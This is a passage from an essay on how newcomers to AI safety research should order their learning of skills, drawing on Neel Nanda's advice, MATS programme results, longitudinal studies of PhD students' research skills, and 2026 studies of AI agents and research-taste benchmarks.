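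Darwin's case is mixed evidence for Nanda's order. He handled the material for years on the voyage before he found his great problem, as the order predicts, but his long search for a mechanism conflicts with Nanda's rule of pivoting by default every week or two. The commenter wanted researchers to follow their taste more and have more fun, and made no exception for beginners. Nanda agrees that exploration should eventually feel like play, but in *How I Think About My Research Process* he tells beginners not to worry about this at first, because following their curiosity works only once their intuitions are well calibrated.

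Conceptual research is a harder test of Nanda's claim. In *How to do conceptual research* (2024), Chi Nguyen interviewed Caspar Oesterheld about how he came up with surrogate goals. A surrogate goal is an extra goal given to an AI so that anyone who threatens the AI will target that goal instead of something people care about. Oesterheld had spent the equivalent of six months full-time, over two years, on how two factions with powerful AI might bargain. Much of this time went to narrow projects, such as modeling how moral advocacy in China would affect future bargaining problems. On most days he also thought about bargaining in general, on walks or in discussions. He had the idea in a conversation with Tobias Baumann, when he wondered whether there was a way to protect one side that would not be so bad for the other.

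Oesterheld partly agrees with Nanda. He thinks the amount of time he spent mattered because it gave him useful heuristics, and that thinking only at a very high level is probably fruitless. "You have to pass the time somehow," he said. But he also thinks it was really important to keep up the high-level thinking alongside the narrow projects, because otherwise a researcher can waste a lot of time on largely irrelevant technical questions. He practiced the fast and slow skills together. This is one success story told in hindsight, so we can't tell from it whether practicing them together caused the idea.

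Oesterheld has since moved to Redwood Research, where, according to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld*, he works on how well AI models reason about questions whose answers nobody can verify. Progress on such questions comes through argument, and there may never be a result that settles who was right, so sorting skills by how soon results arrive gives little guidance. A learner can still get quick criticism of an argument, but it comes from other people's judgment.

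Even within experimental work, some important skills have slow feedback loops. One reader of Nanda's guide agreed that people with little machine learning experience should avoid projects that need a lot of computing power, because mistakes are expensive and each attempt is slow. But the reader also pointed out that companies value experience with large GPU clusters. Someone who always practices what gives the fastest feedback may put off a skill that would help her get hired. Perez recommends keeping frequent runs under about 16 hours, by using a smaller model or fewer test examples, so that a researcher can start one in the evening and read the results in the morning.

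### Choosing a field

A beginner can get a research problem from a mentor, but has to choose a field before knowing which mentors to ask. A recent graduate who was starting AI safety research alone called this choice "Stage 0" in a comment on Nanda's guide. The graduate worried that everything learned afterward would depend on the choice of research agenda, and asked whether someone working full-time should spend hours, days or weeks on it before learning the basics.

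Nanda replied that he strongly favored exploring options, but that trying some of the basics was one of the best ways to do it. Many people who are new to interpretability spend a weekend on a small project for their MATS application. He expects this to teach them much more about whether they want to do such work than reading and thinking would. Trying things is less helpful, he said, for people who care less about personal fit than about how a field's work would make AI safer. He also thought it valuable to understand the key recent papers in each subfield. He warned against spending all one's time looking for the best thing to do and never doing anything. The graduate recognized the habit and described following links from one article to the next, each recommending a different path.

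The exception matters more than Nanda's brief mention suggests, because a person can enjoy working in a field that will never succeed. In *Two rules for good research taste*, a machine learning researcher describes choosing Bayesian machine learning as a young apprentice because the mathematics was difficult, despite already being a good programmer who wanted to do empirical work. After years of study, the researcher understood why the approach would never work and felt sure that the professors and postdocs must have known. A weekend project might well have made things worse by confirming how enjoyable the work was.

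The researcher now distrusts any research direction that needs a lot of mathematics and has more promise than results. A newcomer could apply that rule in a few days by checking whether a field's methods beat simpler ones. She could make this strategic choice using other people's results, without years of her own. The rule would also reject some theories that prove useful late, and the researcher admits that one theory of very wide neural networks did prove useful.

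Nanda gives newcomers similar help, but later. His guide lists research directions that he considers fads, including small refinements to sparse autoencoders, and he deliberately put the list after the small practice projects, where he thinks novelty doesn't matter. This works for someone who has already settled on interpretability. Someone still choosing between fields would get more use from Olah's way to avoid sticking with a direction just because of the time already spent on it. He suggests that every year or two a researcher take a week or two to list the most promising other directions and ask which she would choose if starting from scratch.

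## What training programmes and AI agents show

Mentors draw their advice mostly from their own careers. Programmes that train many people and studies that follow students for years could be better evidence about the order in which people learn research skills. A newer question is whether beginners still have to start with coding if AI agents can now do most of it.

### Nanda's own program

Nanda applies his advice in his MATS stream. For the round that began in autumn 2025, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up. About 32 of them would join a five-week online exploration phase. They would prepare part-time for three weeks, including projects of a few days, and then do a two-week full-time sprint in pairs. Nanda would choose about eight people, based largely on the sprints, for the twelve weeks in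 Berkeley, where each pair would write a paper under his supervision.

After admission, the training programme closely follows the learning plan in Nanda's guide. The application doesn't, because applicants have to complete a whole small project. They can take a problem from Nanda's list, but they still have to write up their findings for a skeptical reader, which comes later in the guide.

Nanda also lists good taste among the qualities he looks for, and explains it as choosing interesting problems and making good decisions. Yet his guide tells beginners to ignore taste. These views are consistent because selecting people is different from teaching them. A mentor with twelve weeks can't teach a skill that takes years, so he has good reason to pick people who already have some of it. But that means a beginner who wants one of those places has reason not to ignore taste completely.

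By August 2025, Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers over three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers. He reported that all recent scholars in the research phase had published at a top machine learning venue, and that five of the eight in the previous round had arrived with minimal interpretability experience. So some newcomers can produce publishable work within months if they rely on a mentor's judgment.

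These results can't show that Nanda's order is the best one. He picked people who had already done well on a research task, and they might have succeeded whatever they practiced first. He also had no comparison group. In the previous round, eight to ten people who had not reached the research phase still wrote papers based on their sprints with his help, which suggests that many of his applicants were close to publishing anyway.

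A fair test would randomly assign people either to choose their own problems from the start or to borrow them, but it would need more people than Nanda takes. If half of one group and a quarter of the other went on to write a good paper, he would need about 58 people in each group, or nearly four full exploration phases, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### What MATS scholars report

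MATS surveyed the scholars in its winter 2023–24 program, which had 63 participants across all its mentors. On average, they rated their improvement at 1.93 points out of 10 for breadth of knowledge, 1.53 for depth of technical skills and 1.35 for research taste.

Taste improved least of the three, as Nanda would predict, but its gain was almost 90% as large as the technical one. That is surprising after a single programme if strategic taste takes years to develop. MATS defined taste broadly, to include which hypotheses to consider and how to present findings, so scholars may have been reporting better tactical taste. They may also have become more confident in their taste without improving it much.

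A self-rating shows what people believe they learned, which can differ a lot from what others see. In *Faculty mentors', graduate students', and performance-based assessments of students' research skill development*, Feldon, Maher and colleagues (2014) found that students and their mentors usually named different strengths and weaknesses in the same student. The MATS survey also had no comparison group, so some of the gain might have come from doing any research for three more months. MATS's more recent published figures cover careers and papers, and don't separate one skill from another. For example, 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security.

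In 2023–24, MATS paid a testing company to check some applicants' general programming ability. For the cohort starting in January 2027, it gives applicants to its empirical track one or two standardized assessments of research taste and technical implementation. MATS evidently thinks applicants already differ in taste in ways a test can detect. That fits Nanda's order if the test mainly measures tactical taste, or if the people who do well on it already have research experience.

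### Doctoral students' skills, measured year by year

Education researchers have measured the order more directly, though not in AI. For *Performance-based assessment of graduate student research skills* (2013), Timmerman, Feldon and colleagues asked 100 graduate students (55 of them doctoral) in science, engineering and mathematics to write a research proposal in the fall and revise it in the spring. Raters who didn't know the students' identities or experience scored ten skills from 0 (absent) to 3 (proficient).

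Students with at most two semesters of earlier research experience improved at explaining why their question mattered, using the literature, framing testable hypotheses and planning data analysis. More experienced students were already better at the first three and did not improve significantly at them, but they did improve at data analysis and at drawing conclusions from data. Neither group improved much at considering alternative explanations.

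This is weak evidence against Nanda's order, even though students seemed to learn to frame a question before they learned to interpret results. Framing a question well on paper is different from choosing one that turns out to be worth asking, and nobody checked how the projects turned out. Many students also had to describe data they had not yet collected, which may have affected their scores. The evidence that students learned to interpret results later rests partly on a result with a p-value of 0.047, in a study that made twenty such comparisons, so chance alone would produce about one result that strong.

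Feldon's group later followed biology PhD students for four years, scoring something each student had written alone every year. Kang, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting threshold concepts through Bayesian knowledge tracing*, analyzed the 84 students who submitted work every year. These are their average scores for some of the thirteen skills, on nearly the same scale:

| Skill | Year 1 | Year 4 |
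|---|---|---|
| Experimental design | 1.92 | 1.98 |
| Setting the study in context | 1.90 | 1.82 |
| Framing testable hypotheses | 1.48 | 1.53 |
| Using controls and replication | 1.30 | 1.43 |
| Basing conclusions on results | 1.12 | 1.53 |
| Identifying alternative explanations | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Analyzing data | 0.51 | 1.14 |
| Presenting results | 0.39 | 1.22 |

The pattern is similar to the earlier one. Students began with fairly good scores for framing hypotheses and for design but hardly improved in these areas, while their data skills started very low and grew most. After four years, they were still weak at considering other explanations. This fits Nanda's view that rigor matures late, but the early lead in framing hypotheses fits his advice less well. The group did not measure hands-on laboratory skills, so the scores leave out much of what Nanda wants beginners to practice first.

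Kang and colleagues also tested Nanda's premise that some skills help people acquire others. For each pair of skills, they asked whether knowing how good a student was at one improved their prediction of her score on the other a year later. Suppose the model puts the chance that she has learned to use controls at L, and the chance that she could already draw sound conclusions the year before at S. It then raises its estimate to

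L + (1 − L) × S × k

where k measures how much the first skill helps with the second. With L at 40%, S at 70% and k at 0.35, the estimate rises to about 55%.

Only one of the thirteen skills, using controls and replication, clearly depended on others. Nine skills helped predict it, including framing hypotheses and designing experiments. This is only weak evidence that rigor builds on many other skills, because even the best predictions had a correlation of just 0.08 with students' actual scores. Skill at data analysis didn't significantly improve predictions of how well students would frame hypotheses, but with only 84 students, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

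Feldon, Litson and colleagues (2019) studied a larger sample of 297 students from the same project in *Postdocs' Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students' Skill Development*. When they sorted students by their mix of skills, they found three groups that differed mainly in overall level. Students who were good at one skill were generally good at the rest, which makes it harder to argue that people learn the skills one at a time. About half of the students had scores that stayed flat or fell slightly over the four years, so time spent in research did not reliably make people better at it.

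Students in labs where postdocs actively took part in discussions had about four times the odds of steady improvement, though the estimate is imprecise (95% interval 1.6 to 11). None of the study's measures of advisors' mentoring predicted improvement. The difference between labs may arise because livelier labs attract better students. Still, a beginner might learn a lot of the rigor she needs from people a few years ahead of her, and save her short meetings with a senior mentor for choosing problems.

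### What AI agents can and can't do

Agents can now do most of the work Nanda wants beginners to practice first. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and had researchers who wrote those papers review the results. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus money for GPUs. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help, but the reviewers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

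The agents didn't have to find a problem, and their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human researchers had started with. They went wrong later. One had planned to explore for 42 hours and compare several methods, but settled on the first after five hours because it gave some basic positive results. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the resulting paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap". In Nanda's terms, these agents lacked tactical taste and rigor.

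Both agents also dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. Nanda tells learners to pivot readily, but this advice can lead them to make the same mistake if they can't tell whether the idea or the test was bad.

This was a small study, and the reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the papers. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

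Newer models are much better at choosing experiments when feedback is quick. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill separately from coding. A model or a human expert described each experiment, and the same coding agent ran it in either case and reported the result. They used eight AI research tasks, each with a numerical score, and allowed 40 hours on a single GPU. If an expert needed 20 hours to reach a score and a model needed 10, they counted the model as having twice the expert's taste.

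Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 times the expert level (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. AI can therefore already beat experienced researchers at part of what Nanda calls tactical taste. They chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, whereas the agents in the earlier study had no score to improve and had to decide what would count as an answer.

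Models do worse at judging and producing research ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether they could pick the better of two AI safety proposals, using 92 pairs that experienced researchers had rated. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimated agreement among humans was 77%.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with the papers researchers published in 2026. The models reached only 18% of the human level at matching those papers' ideas. Experts who reviewed the proposals blind gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared, which suggests that the models' unmatched ideas were not mainly good ones that researchers had overlooked. The models were better at finding the directions a field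 was pursuing than at turning them into concrete approaches, which doesn't fit neatly with an order in which choosing a direction comes last.

Two less formal studies are harder to interpret. *TastyBench* (2025) used Nanda's broad definition of taste and tested whether models could predict which of 38 papers would gain citations fastest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, but these are old models, and the researchers called citation speed a flawed measure.

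*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* (2026) tested whether models could guess the hidden follow-up experiments in four AI safety papers, with up to 64 proposals allowed for each paper. Between them, the models guessed all eight experiments in one paper but only two of seven in another. Results varied more between papers than between models. Sensible experiments that the human researchers hadn't run counted as misses, and one commenter doubted that anyone could conclude much from so few papers.

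### Why AI is a poor guide to human learning

AI seems to have become good at research skills in roughly Nanda's order, with coding first, then choosing experiments on a scored task, and judging ideas still behind. Faster feedback may be part of the reason, since developers can train a model on thousands of coding problems that a computer checks. But developers may also have chosen to train models on coding because it is commercially valuable. A model has also read a huge number of papers before it runs its first experiment, whereas Nanda wants people to start coding early.

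The tests differ too. Researchers can score code within minutes, but testing strategic taste directly would take years, so they compare a model's choices with human opinions, citations or later papers instead. A model could do badly on those tests partly because its good ideas differed from people's, although the expert reviews in IdeaTaste are evidence against this.

The agents show that it is possible to be very good at engineering and still be bad at research. This is a useful warning to beginners who expect taste to appear automatically after enough coding, but it doesn't show whether they could develop taste without learning to code.

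### Whether beginners should still start with experiments

L Rudolf L already recommended practising judgment early, and AI agents make this more attractive. If an agent can build an experiment overnight, a beginner can test more of her own ideas and may learn sooner which were good.

The gain has limits. The learner in the earlier example has 1,000 hours, and each of her projects takes 520. If coding and debugging take 60% of that time and an agent cuts it to zero, each project will take 208 hours, and she will finish nearly five instead of two. The typical error in her estimate of how often she chooses well will fall from 35 percentage points to about 23. That is a real improvement, but five results are still very few, and an agent can't make other researchers decide any sooner whether her work was useful.

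There is also a good argument for keeping the early practice, because learners have to notice when an agent's report looks convincing but the dataset is too small or the conclusion doesn't follow. Someone who has never found a silent bug in her own experiment may not think to check an agent's work for one. Nguyen could spot the flaw in the agent's paper after months of work on the same question.

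AI feedback doesn't yet solve this problem. The AI reviewers that the agents consulted raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but listed the fatal ones among many minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A beginner who asked an AI to review her project could easily make the same mistake, because knowing which criticism matters most is part of taste.

Nanda's 2025 advice to applicants is consistent with both arguments. He strongly recommended using language models, especially to get into a new field, and allowed them for coding and writing because he wanted to see how people would work with the tools they would actually have. He also held applicants responsible for the quality of everything they submitted. An applicant who follows this advice can spend less time typing code but still has to understand the experiment well enough to defend it.

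The best change may therefore be to shift emphasis within Nanda's first group of skills. Writing and debugging code matter less than they did, but interpreting results and checking for errors matter at least as much. A learner could write a few experiments herself, then have an agent run many more while she predicts each result and looks for mistakes in the reports. Jaffe and Sherburn's human experts worked similarly, describing experiments for an agent to code. But they already had research experience, so their results don't show whether a novice could learn good judgment this way.
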